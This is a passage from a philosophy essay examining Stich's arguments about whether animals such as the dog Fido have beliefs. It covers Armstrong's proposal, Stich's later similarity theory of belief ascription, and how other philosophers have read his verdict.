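Humans having M is therefore some evidence that dogs have it. But the inequality doesn't show how strong that evidence is, and M could still be improbable in dogs even with it.

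The human case also gives the hypothesis of a shared cause no advantage in simplicity when the behaviour evolved separately in the two lineages, which is why "slave-making" in ants is no reason to credit ants with a slaveholder's motives. The same is true when the two species are known to use relevantly different neural machinery. A third exception, which Sober mentions only in a footnote, seems the most important for dogs. If the ancestor already had A, both hypotheses require just one change. Going back to remembered food is common among mammals, so dogs and humans probably inherited it from a common ancestor. But counting evolutionary changes can't refute someone who thinks that belief arrived late, along with human language, that early mammals found their food by some simpler mechanism, and that dogs still do.

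Psychologists have often preferred the simpler mechanism anyway. C. Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, was a fox terrier called Tony, who got out of his garden by putting his head under the gate's latch, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Tony may have known what lifting the latch would do, or he may just have associated the latch with getting into the street and pushed at it without knowing how it worked.

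In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree with the general view among philosophers that Morgan's argument for his rule is fatally flawed. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If he was right, behaviour that the lower faculty can produce gives us no reason to think the higher one evolved.

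Fido may likewise have learned to scratch at doors without working out what his master will do. But even on the simpler account, Tony wants to get out. Applied to Fido, that account drops the inference about the door but keeps most of the rest of the episode. It may also apply to people, who often go to the refrigerator out of habit.

### Same behaviour, different process

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that biological continuity between humans and other animals hides a deep discontinuity in how their minds work. One experiment they discuss shows how two species can succeed at the same task in different ways. Two baboons and two people saw a set of sixteen icons, either all alike or all different, and had to pick another set of the same kind. Both species learned to do this and could do it with new icons. The researchers then reduced the first set to two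 icons, which made hardly any difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were alike, but fell to chance when they were different. We should expect this if the baboons had been comparing the *amount* of variety in the sets, since two different icons contain only a little more variety than two identical ones. Most people instead treat "same" and "different" as a yes-or-no matter.

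From many such results, Penn and colleagues conclude that only humans reason about relations between relations, including logical ones. If so, Fido probably can't combine two beliefs about the door in the way Stich describes. But they also hold that animals learn about and act on the relations they can perceive much as we do, and this seems to be enough for Fido to take the bone to be in the next room. More recent evidence may show that animals can make some logical inferences too. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, cites studies of logical inference in a grey parrot, chimpanzees and baboons.

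That abstract treats it as nearly trivial that some animals have beliefs, although it sets a higher standard than Stich's sketch. It requires that animals with beliefs have some representations with a language-like structure, and that they form, store and update their beliefs much as humans do. The second requirement yields specific predictions. For example, people who choose between two things they like about equally tend to like the rejected one less afterwards, and researchers have observed this in other species. Shared quirks like this are better evidence that animals' beliefs work like ours than a general resemblance in behaviour is, because there is no obvious reason why a mechanism that merely got the animal to its food would produce them.

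The parity argument makes a good case that dogs have states that work like simple beliefs about where things are, but a weaker case that they reason from those beliefs as we do.

### Fido and the buried bone

The case against animal beliefs concerns their content. When Fido paws at the spot where he saw his master bury a meaty bone, we naturally say he believes a meaty bone is buried in the yard. Stich argues that this can't be quite right, because Fido doesn't have the concept of a bone.

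Fido can recognise typical bones fairly well in fairly normal conditions. But he presumably has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or in Stich's other example, the collar bone of a blue whale. (Whales have no collar bones, but nobody would conclude from this mistake that Stich lacked the concept of a bone.) A realistic plastic bone, partly covered with flavoured soy protein, would fool Fido, and nothing anyone did would count as explaining the difference to him. Stich then asks us to imagine a human who is as "irremediably ignorant" about bones as Fido is. We would surely hesitate to say that this person believed there was a bone in the yard, so we should not say it of Fido.

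The same goes for meat, yards and burying. In full, the argument is roughly this:

1. To believe that a meaty bone is buried in the yard, a creature must have the concepts of meat, bone, burying and yard.
2. To have the concept of a bone, a creature must know some basic facts about bones, or at least be able to learn them.
3. Fido doesn't know these facts and can't learn them.
4. So Fido does not believe that a meaty bone is buried in the yard.
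5. A similar argument rules out just about any other content sentence we might try.
6. So we cannot say what Fido believes.
7. If we cannot say what a creature believes, we cannot explain its behaviour by its beliefs.
8. So we cannot explain Fido's behaviour by his beliefs.

Davidson held that we could never have good enough grounds for crediting a dog with the background beliefs it would need. This argument relies on the more ordinary claim that we already know enough about dogs to be confident that Fido lacks those beliefs.

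### How much a dog must know about bones

The weakest premise about Fido's concepts is the one that sets the standard for having them. The fake bone example conflates two failures. Fido can't tell the fake from a real bone by looking, but neither could most people if the fake were good enough. The more serious failure is that he can't understand that something might look and smell like a bone without being one. Even that isn't quite certain, because a dog that seizes the fake, chews through the soy and then drops the plastic has at least stopped treating the object as what it was after.

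People can also have concepts that they understand badly. Tyler Burge's example is a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient has misunderstood the word, but Burge holds that he still has the concept of arthritis. Critics replied that he instead has a concept that matches his misunderstanding. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) answers that no concept can match it, because the patient thinks of his own understanding as partial. Fido has no such thought about bones. Nor can anyone correct Fido as a doctor can correct the patient, which is presumably why Stich made his imaginary human irremediably ignorant. Burge's example therefore lowers the standard for having a concept in the case of people, but not clearly in the case of dogs.

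Young children are a bigger problem for the argument. Kristin Andrews's textbook *The Animal Mind* raises the case of a child who says "There is a meaty bone buried in the backyard". The child's concepts of a bone and a backyard differ from an adult's, and an expert's are different again, but we would normally credit the child with the belief. Stich could reply that she will learn, but what she learns later doesn't seem to affect what she believes now. If her present understanding is enough for her to have the belief, the standard for Fido is too high. The irremediably ignorant human may also be a poor guide, because someone who could never learn that plastic bones are not bones would be severely impaired, and our reluctance to say what he believes might come from uncertainty about the rest of his mind.

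Psychologists' theories of concepts don't settle the standard either. *The Animal Mind* describes an argument by Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes that most such theories presuppose language and that the rest can't be tested on animals. If having the concept of a bone means representing the necessary and sufficient conditions for being one, Fido probably doesn't have it. On another theory, a concept is an ideal example, or prototype, with which we compare other things. Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a sofa as furniture more quickly than they do a sewing machine table. A creature with a prototype of a bone should do well with typical bones and badly with odd ones, as Fido does. Stich cites this pattern as evidence that Fido lacks our concept of a bone, but on the prototype theory it is evidence that he has *some* concept, though it may not match ours. Tom Regan later replied to Stich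 that having a concept is a matter of degree.

The claim that the argument rules out nearly every other content sentence is also doubtful. Penn and colleagues think that only humans form general categories based on structural rather than perceptual criteria, but they report that baboons can learn to treat two objects as the same according to whether they have eaten them. So "there is something to eat down there" might come closer to what Fido believes than any sentence about bones. We readily say that toddlers believe there is food in the cupboard, though most of them know nothing about nutrition, so Fido's ignorance of nutrition need not rule out this description of his belief.

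### From "we cannot say" to "we cannot explain"

Even if no content sentence fits Fido, his beliefs may still explain what he does. The argument that they can't has some force for single actions, since "he is digging because he has a belief" explains almost nothing. Starzak and Newen accept this, but argue that having beliefs can also explain patterns in behaviour. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, and knowing that an ant has detected it is enough to predict more or less what the ant will do. But knowing that Harry believes the sun is shining is not enough to predict what he will do, since he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. If Fido digs for the bone when he is hungry, ignores it when he is full and chases other dogs away from the spot, he is more like Harry than like the ant, and we could know this without having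 a sentence for what he believes.

"We cannot explain" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that we can't state the explanation. But Fido's belief could still make him dig even if we can't find the right words for it. To conclude that he has no beliefs, we would also need to assume that a creature has beliefs only if we can say what they are.

*The Animal Mind* states the argument with that extra premise and presents Stich as arguing against animal belief. His case against animal belief does end by calling it "quite absurd" to suggest that dogs have beliefs, but he then questions the premise. Starzak and Newen interpret him more cautiously, as holding that we could never say what an animal believes even if it had beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the opposite mistake to *The Animal Mind*, listing him with Jerry Fodor and Peter Carruthers as a defender of animal thought.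 It also says their shared view requires inner states built like the sentences that report them, but Stich's sketch has no such requirement.

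## Armstrong's way out and Stich's verdict that the question has no answer

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong proposed that we can talk about a dog's beliefs without being able to say exactly what they are. His example was a dog that seems to believe it has a bone buried somewhere. We naturally explain what the dog does by its beliefs, and Armstrong took this as some reason to think the explanation makes sense. But the dog plainly lacks our concepts of burying and bones, so he worried that crediting it with the belief might be "concealed nonsense". His solution was to distinguish between opaque and transparent reports of belief. Stich thought this failed, and his reasons led him to his own answer.

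### Armstrong's proposal

On Armstrong's view, only an opaque report gives the actual content of a belief. A transparent report is a looser way of talking, and it is useful when we don't know the exact content. When we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we are, or should be, making only a transparent report. It means that the dog has a belief of the form R(a, b), where:

- a is a concept of the dog's that picks out the same individual as our words "the dog's master";
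- b is a concept of the dog's that picks out the same thing as our words "the door";
- R is a concept of the dog's that applies to the same pairs of things as our word "at", or to much the same pairs.

The dog may think of its master mainly by his smell, and of the door as the thing that opens when it barks. Our report of what the dog believes can still be true, because these ways of thinking pick out the right man and the right door. Armstrong expected psychologists to discover the exact content of such beliefs, though he thought this might take generations.

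The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Armstrong's proposal as an objection to Davidson's argument from opacity, although Armstrong's book appeared two years before "Thought and Talk". Davidson tried to block this fallback with his argument from holism.

### A swap that English does not allow

Stich first objected that Armstrong had misdescribed how we talk. Take the sentence "Todd believes that the Postmaster General is Irish". As with Tom's belief about Cicero, a transparent reading lets us replace "the Postmaster General" but not "is Irish". Armstrong needs more freedom than this, because the dog's concept of one thing being *at* another may differ from ours just as much as its concept of its master does. His reports must stay true when we swap predicates as well, provided that the predicates are co-extensive, meaning that they are true of exactly the same things. The following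 inference would have to be valid:

1. S believes that Pa.
2. (∀x)(Px ↔ Qx), so whatever is P is also Q, and the other way round.
3. So S believes that Qa.

In Stich's counterexample, a teacher called Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class. Suppose the people who are going to audit the class happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. If the inference were valid, it would follow that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. But Jones may never have thought about pandas. No reading of the original sentence allows this conclusion, so English has no construction of the kind Armstrong describes, and we can't be using one when we talk about dogs.

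This seems right about English, and it matters for Fido because the troublesome words are usually in the predicate. If we say that Fido believes, of a certain object, that it is a bone, we still credit him with the concept of a bone. Kristin Andrews overlooks this in *The Animal Mind*, where she has Armstrong say that Fido believes, of the bone and the yard, that the one is buried in the other. "Buried in" is still part of what Fido is said to believe. She also takes Stich to object to swapping names, as when someone infers from Lois's belief about Clark Kent that she believes the same of Superman. But Stich accepts that we can swap names in a transparent report, and objects instead to swapping predicates.

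Armstrong could try to block the panda inference by requiring the two predicates to be true of the same things in possible cases as well as actual ones. Someone could audit a class without ever having seen a panda, so the predicates would fail this test and the inference about Jones would be blocked. But Fido's concept would then be less likely to count as matching ours, because a good enough plastic bone would fool him, even if nobody has ever made one.

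### An invented verb

Stich regarded this objection as fairly superficial, because Armstrong could reply by adding a new verb to English. Stich defined one for him, "believes*", roughly as follows. "S believes* that R(a, b)" is true if and only if:

- there are expressions a′ and b′ that stand for the same things as a and b;
- there is a predicate R′ that is true of the same things as R, or nearly the same;
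- "S believes that R′(a′, b′)" is true when we read it opaquely.

"Fido believes* his master is at the door" therefore means that some opaque report of this general kind is true, without specifying which. The new verb allows every swap that Armstrong needs. Jones believes* that the chairman has witnessed the birth of a panda, but this is harmless because nobody would take "believes*" to describe how Jones sees the matter. "Believes*" doesn't explain what we now mean when we talk about animals' beliefs, but animals could have beliefs whatever we mean.

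However, "Fido believes* that his master is at the door" can be true only if some opaque report of Fido's belief is true. Armstrong assumed that there is such a report and that we just don't know it yet. Stich thought this was wrong, though he saw why it is tempting. It would give us a single theory of human and animal behaviour, and it would explain our difficulty in saying what dogs believe by our ignorance about dogs.

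The definition may also be stricter than Armstrong's proposal. Armstrong wrote about the dog's *concepts*, while Stich framed his definition in terms of expressions and predicates, which belong to a language. A dog with concepts that nobody has words for could satisfy Armstrong's condition but not Stich's. Carruthers defends a position close to Armstrong's in *On being Simple Minded*, using the example of an ape that fishes for termites. We don't know how much she knows about termites or how she thinks of them, but we know that she believes, of the termites in the mound, that they are there. Carruthers calls this describing a thought from the outside. Scientists can map the limits of a creature's concept by experiment, even if the concept is so alien that no human could think with it.

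Carruthers also rejects the assumption that a thought is real only if someone else could think it too. Einstein may have had thoughts so sophisticated that nobody else could think them, and they would still have been thoughts. On this view we can credit the dog with a belief even if no opaque report of it is possible, but we have to give up Armstrong's promise that psychologists will one day be able to tell us exactly what the dog believes.

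### What a complete study of Fido would find

Stich imagined ideal research to show that even this would not supply an opaque report. In his example, Fido performs all his tricks for a bone and gnaws it for hours, but refuses dog biscuits and any table scrap that isn't a bone. Stich grants, for the sake of argument, that this is enough for Fido to have a concept. It isn't quite our concept of a bone, because Fido ignores some very small and very large bones and accepts some fakes. But psychologists could find out which objects, actual or possible, set off his "bone-recognising" mechanism. The answer would probably be a complicated list of shapes, textures, colours and degrees of hardness, and of the combinations of organic molecules that give an object the right taste and smell.

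Suppose that after years of work the psychologists complete the list. Fido shows his bone response when, and only when, an object is P₁ & P₂ & … & Pₙ. Now someone puts such a bone in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. We might try to say what he believes in either of two ways:

- Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him.
- Fido believes that there is an object in front of him that is P₁ & P₂ & … & Pₙ.

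Stich has already argued that Fido lacks the concept of a bone, which rules out the first report. The second is even less plausible, because only someone who knows a lot of geometry and organic chemistry could have that belief. So the psychologists would know exactly what Fido responds to but would still have no content sentence for his belief.

The argument shows that a list of triggers is not a report of what a creature believes. But Stich concludes that *nothing* we could discover would help, and he considers only one kind of discovery. Psychologists can also investigate which of several descriptions of a thing guides an animal's behaviour. *The Animal Mind* describes how José Bermúdez interpreted experiments from the 1940s in which rats learned where to find food in a cross-shaped maze. A rat could learn that the food comes after a certain series of movements, that it lies in a certain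 position relative to the rat, that it is at a certain place in the room, or that it is at a certain place in the maze. The rats still found the food when they started from a different point, which counts against the first two possibilities. They also found it after the experimenters moved the maze within the room, which counts against the third. Bermúdez concluded that the rats believed the food was at a certain place in the maze.

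Stich could reply that a rat lacks the concept of a maze, just as Fido lacks the concept of a bone. Bermúdez invites this reply by stating the rat's belief in terms of coordinates. But the experiments tell us something about how the rat represents the food's location, which a report with "believes*" leaves out. Andrews and Susana Monsó make the general point in the 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal cognition. They say that controlled studies could specify animals' beliefs much more precisely than Davidson and Stich allowed.

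### Shared beliefs instead of true ones

Stich thought the difficulty comes from how we assign content to beliefs. We are comfortable saying what someone believes only if we can assume that they have a broad network of related beliefs "largely isomorphic with our own", or similar in structure. The less of our network they share, the clearer it becomes that they lack our concepts. This condition applies to one area at a time. Suppose someone shares most of our beliefs about farming but few of our beliefs about medicine. We can easily say what they believe about a cow, but perhaps not what they believe about a fever.

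Stich credits Davidson with a similar observation, but Davidson requires most of the background beliefs to be *true*, while Stich requires them to be *shared*. If most of our beliefs are true, the two conditions will usually give the same result. To show that agreement is what matters, Stich considers a subject who lacks many of our beliefs but has no false ones. We would find it just as hard to say what this subject believes as if they had false beliefs in place of the missing ones. A physicist from the distant future might have beliefs that are almost entirely true and almost entirely unfamiliar to us. She would seem to meet Davidson's condition, but we could not say what she believed about physics.

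Starzak and Newen also point out that Davidson thought a creature needs endlessly many beliefs to have even one, while Stich allows for subjects with far fewer beliefs than we have. So for Stich, Fido's limited knowledge of bones makes it hard to say what he believes, but it doesn't follow that he has no beliefs.

Starzak and Newen note that Stich requires two networks to be only similar, not identical, but they object that he assumes we know how similar they must be. Stich also says little about where dogs and people might agree. A dog and its owner both seem to believe that doors can be open or shut, that the kitchen is at the end of the hall, and that a bowl stays where someone left it. Their beliefs about the layout of the house may overlap far more than their beliefs about anatomy. By Stich's principle, we might then be able to say, at least roughly, what a dog believes about where things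 are.

Stich accepted that the principle itself needs explaining. He left that for a book he was then writing, *The Case Against Belief*.

### Two features that can come apart

A critic can get from "we cannot say what Fido believes" to "Fido believes nothing" only by assuming that a belief must have specifiable content. Armstrong comes close to granting this in his remark about concealed nonsense, but Stich pointed out that nobody had argued for it.

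The requirement also has consequences for people that Stich calls "perverse". He imagines a future scientist explaining the accepted theory of her day to her students. If the theory is radically different from anything we know, we can't state what she believes, so by this standard she isn't expressing beliefs. The same would be true of ancient people whose picture of the world was odd enough, and perhaps of living people whose culture is very unlike ours.

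Stich traces the dilemma to our expecting beliefs to have the functional role that common-sense psychology describes and also expecting to be able to say what they are beliefs *that*. Our neighbours' beliefs reliably meet both expectations. But a creature's states could interact in all the right ways even if its whole store of information were organised quite differently from ours. Stich allows that such a creature might be a person, an animal or a machine. He calls states that have the functional role of belief but no specifiable content "belief-like".

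Both halves of the dilemma can seem convincing because they concern different features of belief. The comparison between Fido and the man at the refrigerator is about functional role, and the argument about bones is about content, so each could be right about the feature it addresses.

### The price of either answer

Suppose that we count Fido's belief-like states as beliefs. Stich mentions three unwelcome results:

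- We can't complete the sentence "Fido believes that …".
- We can't readily say when his beliefs are true. If Jones believes that copper conducts electricity, her belief is true if and only if copper conducts electricity. Without a content sentence, we have no such condition to give.
- We can't make much sense of his being rational. Rationality is largely a disposition to draw inferences that usually lead from true beliefs to true beliefs, and this means little if the beliefs are neither true nor false.

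Stich probably overstates these costs. He says that *we* cannot specify the content of a belief, then treats the belief as if it had no content. But the future scientist's theory is presumably true or false even though we can't say what would make it so, and so are the thoughts that only Einstein could think. We can also recognize some of Fido's errors without a sentence that gives the exact content of his belief. If someone has moved the bone, Fido digs, finds nothing and eventually gives up, and it is natural to say that he was wrong. We can also call an inference poor if it regularly sends him to the wrong place. This is far from a full account of truth for dogs, but it suggests that their beliefs need not lack truth values.

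If we don't count belief-like states as beliefs, then animals have no beliefs, and neither do some past or future humans. Stich thinks a deeper problem is that "belief" would become useless for science. Whether a state counted as a belief would depend on how closely its owner resembled us, which makes no difference to how the state works. A zoologist would create the same problem by calling an animal a predator only if the zoologist's own language had a word for its prey. Two animals could hunt in exactly the same way, yet only one would count as a predator, and nobody could base a serious theory of hunting on that distinction. Stich concludes that if specifiable content is necessary for belief, no theory that explains behaviour by beliefs and desires can be right, even for humans.

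Psychologists could avoid most of this problem by keeping the same theory but applying it to "belief-like states" instead of beliefs, whether in dogs or in people. Stich expected that if we revised the concept of belief for scientific purposes, content would be one of the first things we dropped.

But removing content altogether is a much bigger step than no longer requiring that we can state it. In common-sense psychology, content connects beliefs with desires. Fido wants to go into the next room because he believes the thing he wants is there. Carruthers holds that a creature with a mind must have beliefs and desires that interact in ways that depend on their contents, but he denies that anyone must be able to put those contents into words. This seems the better way to revise the concept, because a psychology without content would need another way to explain why a belief about the next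 room combines with one desire and not another.

### Why there is no answer

Stich says "there is no answer" to whether a belief must have specifiable content. The features we associate with belief aren't marked as necessary or unnecessary. Some are more central than others, and content is one of the more central ones, so a belief whose content nobody can specify is peculiar. But our ordinary concept doesn't determine whether it is a peculiar belief or not a belief at all.

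A similar problem arises over whether viruses are alive. They reproduce and evolve, but they have no metabolism of their own. Someone could know all the relevant facts about viruses and still not know whether to call them alive, because the ordinary use of the word doesn't determine which of these features matters more. Stich thinks the question of whether animals have beliefs is "moot" in much the same way. He ends the paper with a paraphrase of his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

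People describe dogs as believing things all the time, which is one reason to doubt that the concept is so evenly divided. Stich could reply that they become less confident when someone asks exactly *what* the dog believes. Carruthers agrees that such questions can make people uncomfortable, but he thinks they then describe the belief from the outside instead of withdrawing the claim that the dog has one. If that is what people do, the ordinary concept depends less on specifiable content than Stich supposed.

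Stich's own arguments also favour attributing beliefs to animals. He finds it perverse to deny beliefs to future scientists because we can't state them, and he thinks a scientific psychology would do better without requiring that we can. Someone who accepts both points could reasonably decide to count Fido's states as beliefs. Stich doesn't, because his verdict is about the concept of belief we have now rather than one we would be wise to adopt.

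### How other philosophers have read the verdict

Andrews reads Stich as arguing that animals have no beliefs, both in her textbook and in her 2016 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Her four-step version of his argument fairly summarizes one half of the dilemma, but not his conclusion.

The same entry adds the qualification that, for Stich, animals do have beliefs if we understand the attribution "purely instrumentally", as a useful device rather than a description of the animal's mind. This is closer to his divided verdict, but it misidentifies the two sides. Stich's case for animal belief requires the belief-desire theory to be roughly *correct* and each belief to be some physical state of the animal. He is therefore contrasting two features of real states, not real beliefs with useful fictions.

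Andrews also says in *The Animal Mind* that Stich was an eliminativist when he gave the argument, meaning that he didn't think anyone had beliefs. The title *The Case Against Belief* suggests some sympathy with that view, but the 1979 paper doesn't argue for it. Stich says there that belief-desire psychology might be true if we count belief-like states as beliefs.

Starzak and Newen read Davidson's argument against animal belief as ontological, concluding that animals don't have beliefs, and Stich's as epistemological, concluding that we could never be justified in ascribing beliefs to them. They say that Andrews and Carruthers read Stich's argument as ontological instead. But Carruthers doesn't mention Stich in the paper they cite, and attributes the argument from "that" clauses to Davidson. Starzak and Newen are also not entirely consistent, since in their introduction they list Stich among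 those who argue that animals have no beliefs.

Starzak and Newen's epistemological reading fits what Stich says about content better than it fits his final verdict. If the problem were only one of justification, there would be a fact about whether Fido has beliefs, but we would be unable to discover it. On Stich's view, though, someone who knew everything about Fido would still have no answer, because the concept of belief doesn't supply one. Starzak and Newen also attribute to Stich the view that there are no good reasons to think animals have beliefs, but he gives such reasons when he compares dogs with people.

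In their 2021 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Andrews and Monsó also describe Stich's problem as epistemological. They take it to be the difficulty of choosing between descriptions of the tree that the cat went up. But that is Davidson's problem, which arises because too many content sentences seem to fit the dog equally well, whereas Stich's problem is that none of them fits.

Some of the confusion probably comes from how Stich wrote the paper. He argues each side as if it were his own, answering "Do animals have beliefs?" with "Of course they do" at the start of one section and "Of course not" at the start of the next.

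## Stich's later theory of belief ascription, 1978 to 1996

In 1983 Stich published the book he had promised in 1979, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief*. In it he tried to explain why we struggle to say what a creature believes when it shares few of our beliefs. In the fifth chapter, "A Content Theory of Belief", Stich (1983) argued that to report a belief is to compare the believer's state with one of our own. Because a comparison can be good enough for one purpose and not for another, he withdrew his verdict that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer.

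### Reporting a belief by acting it out

On Stich's account, someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" does two things. They claim that Andrea has a belief, and they put on a very short play in which they speak the line "lead floats on mercury" without asserting it. The word "that" points to this performance, much as it points to a gesture in "the boy went like that". (Davidson had proposed this reading of "that" for reports of what people say.) The performance shows which belief the speaker means. "S believes that p" therefore means roughly:

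> S is in a belief state similar to the one that would play the central part in causing me to say "p", if I were saying it now in the way people typically come to say things.

The definition includes "if" because people can believe things that nobody has ever said. Probably no one has sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, but we understand what it would be to believe it. Stich refers to what typically causes assertions, rather than to sincere assertions, because a sincere assertion of p is presumably one caused by the belief that p, which would make the definition circular. The definition doesn't require the believer to have a language, because the speaker supplies the words.

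Other theories of this kind required the two states to have the *same* content. Stich had once looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for sameness of content, but he came to think there were none. One reason was that our judgments of sameness change with our interests. Suppose the producers of a quiz show don't want a child called Alice to win the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's famous equation, and another objects that she knows that E = mc². That sounds true, but it would sound false if Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem. Judgments of similarity vary in the same way. The Soviet Union was more like Canada than like Cuba in climate, but more like Cuba in politics.

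### What makes two beliefs similar

Stich thought that three kinds of similarity matter most. The most basic is similarity of causal pattern, which means that two states would have similar causes and lead to similar inferences and behaviour. Even this similarity can be partial. In one of Stich's examples, a colour-blind man called Peter works first as a shop assistant and later as a night watchman. When the story is about what Peter can see, we hesitate to say he believes a certain ball is red. But when it is about his failure to prevent an explosion by using a red lever, we are willing to say he believed the lever was red, because his belief fits into his practical reasoning as ours would.

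Two people's beliefs can also be similar because they are connected to similar other beliefs. Stich called this "ideological" similarity, though it isn't specifically about politics. Suppose Boris and Marie both say "Abstract art is bourgeois", and agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas of abstract art. Whether we say that they share a belief depends on which of these two subjects matters in the conversation. The shared-background principle from 1979 concerns this kind of similarity, which Stich now treated as one consideration among several.

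Finally, two beliefs can be similar in that they are about the same thing. If a modern American and a Victorian Englishman both say "Ike was a politician", but the American means Eisenhower and the Englishman means a man named Reginald Angell-James, we would normally say that they believe different things. Stich defined this kind of similarity by the words people use to express their beliefs, so it mostly doesn't apply to dogs. But he allowed that a dog's concept might have a causal history connecting it to a particular object or kind of stuff.

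Stich also now denied that "believes" has separate opaque and transparent senses, although he had found the distinction plausible enough when he criticised Armstrong. On his later view, what philosophers call an opaque report is an ordinary report that we judge by strict standards. We tend to apply such standards when the believer speaks our language and we care about exactly which words they would accept. The standards for calling two things similar also vary with context. A gallery visitor can truly say that a Velázquez portrait is very similar to a Rembrandt, even if only one sitter wears earrings. But if an expert in the gallery's laboratory says that a forgery is very similar to the Rembrandt, missing earrings would make her wrong.

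### The woman who remembered McKinley

In the preceding chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich (1983) based his main example on Mrs. T, a woman who had worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her when she was young, and she still talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. Stich simplified the case by supposing that she lost nothing else. A few weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether people die of it, and she could not say whether she herself had died.

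Almost everyone Stich asked said that by then Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. This is a problem for theories that identify a belief only by what it could cause and what could cause it. We can picture her beliefs as sentences on a screen, of which the illness erased all but this one. If someone restored the others, the remaining sentence would interact with them as it used to, so on a purely causal theory it is still the same belief. Stich concluded that what we call a belief depends partly on which other beliefs the person actually has. Mrs. T's state gradually became less like the one we would express by saying "McKinley was assassinated", and there was no moment at which she stopped believing it.

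Stich then imagined Mrs. T in a different context. Someone tells her that her husband is receiving painful electric shocks, and that she can stop them by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated or the green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich found it almost impossible to deny that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated.

One could perhaps deny this, though. Someone who had memorised a sentence in a language they didn't understand could also press the right button if the instructions used the same sentence. They would be acting on a belief about which sentence was correct, and Mrs. T may be doing the same. Alice's case has a similar weakness, because she may know only which symbols to recite. Peter is a better example of the effect of context, since he knows what levers and explosions are.

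Mrs. T can still say her sentence about McKinley, but she has lost nearly everything she once connected with it. Although Fido has no language, what he learned when he saw the bone buried can affect where he goes and when he digs. If connections like these matter more than words, Fido may have a better claim to a belief about his bone than Mrs. T has to one about McKinley.

### When it is true that Fido believes there is a bone

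In 1983 Stich varied Malcolm's story by having Fido chase a squirrel. The squirrel disappears down an alley, and Fido is soon barking at the foot of an oak. We would naturally say that he believes the squirrel is up the tree. But then a sceptic asks whether Fido believes that it is a *squirrel*. Fido would behave the same way towards a squirrel-shaped machine that smelled right, and he doesn't know that squirrels are animals. The report no longer sounds quite right. Stich explained both reactions by the similarity theory. The first conversation requires only a rough match between Fido's state and ours, but the sceptic has drawn attention to the many beliefs about squirrels that Fido lacks.

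The same is true of the buried bone. If a neighbour asks why Fido is digging by the fence instead of under the apple tree, "he believes there is a bone there" is a good answer, because the neighbour only needs to know where Fido expects to find what he wants. But the same answer is too strong if the neighbour wants to know whether Fido distinguishes bones from rubber chews.

Other speakers also help determine what a person's beliefs are about, and Fido lacks that help. Stich says that he can't tell wallabies from other vaguely kangaroo-shaped animals, but he can still believe that wallabies are marsupials, partly because he uses the word "wallaby" as his community does. If Fido chases some other animal that he treats just like a squirrel, we could say that he wrongly believes it is a squirrel. We could also invent the word "furrel" for everything he treats this way, and say that he rightly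 believes it is a furrel. Stich thought that common sense gives no comfortable way to choose between these descriptions.

Stich later rejected his 1979 verdict and the views of those who simply affirm or deny that animals have beliefs. If the question is whether an ordinary English sentence of the form "S believes that p" is ever true of an animal, he wrote, "the answer is clearly yes". But the same sentence about the same animal at the same moment can be false in another conversation. So the sceptic doesn't refute the dog's owner, because they apply different standards.

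Stich's later theory removes a premise from his 1979 case against animal beliefs. That argument assumed that no content sentence fits Fido, but by everyday standards many do. The later theory leaves open the question Stich had declared moot, whether a state could be a belief if *no* content sentence fitted it by any reasonable standard, but that question now concerns creatures much stranger than dogs.

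According to the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, the Nuer people believe that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. Stich thought that ordinary English content sentences may not capture such a belief, but that an anthropologist can still explain at length how it fits the believers' rituals and their other beliefs. We could describe a dog's outlook in much the same way, although the dog has no words for us to borrow.

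### States that are not connected enough to be beliefs

However good the comparison, Fido's state must also be of the right kind to count as a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) used the term "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one clear example, Bela Julesz showed each eye a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots, with part of one copy shifted sideways. People saw that part in front of or behind the rest, but could not say why. Their visual systems must have registered the difference between the two images, but we wouldn't say that the people had *beliefs* about it.

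Stich thought that beliefs differ from such states in two ways. People can normally become conscious of what they believe and report it. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain grammatical rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that English has the rule, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in whatever part of your mind processes speech, you won't draw that conclusion.

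Stich didn't apply the distinction to animals. The test of conscious access is hard to use on them because he explained access by what normal adults can report. The test of inferential connection is more useful. If the information-processing theory that Stich imagined in 1979 is true of Fido, the states in Fido's separate routines look subdoxastic. If a single state can guide his digging and also make him take another route when the gate is shut, it looks much more like a belief. Even so, it would probably combine with far fewer other states than a human belief does. Stich didn't say how many other states a belief must combine with, and a strict minimum would also exclude the beliefs of very young children.

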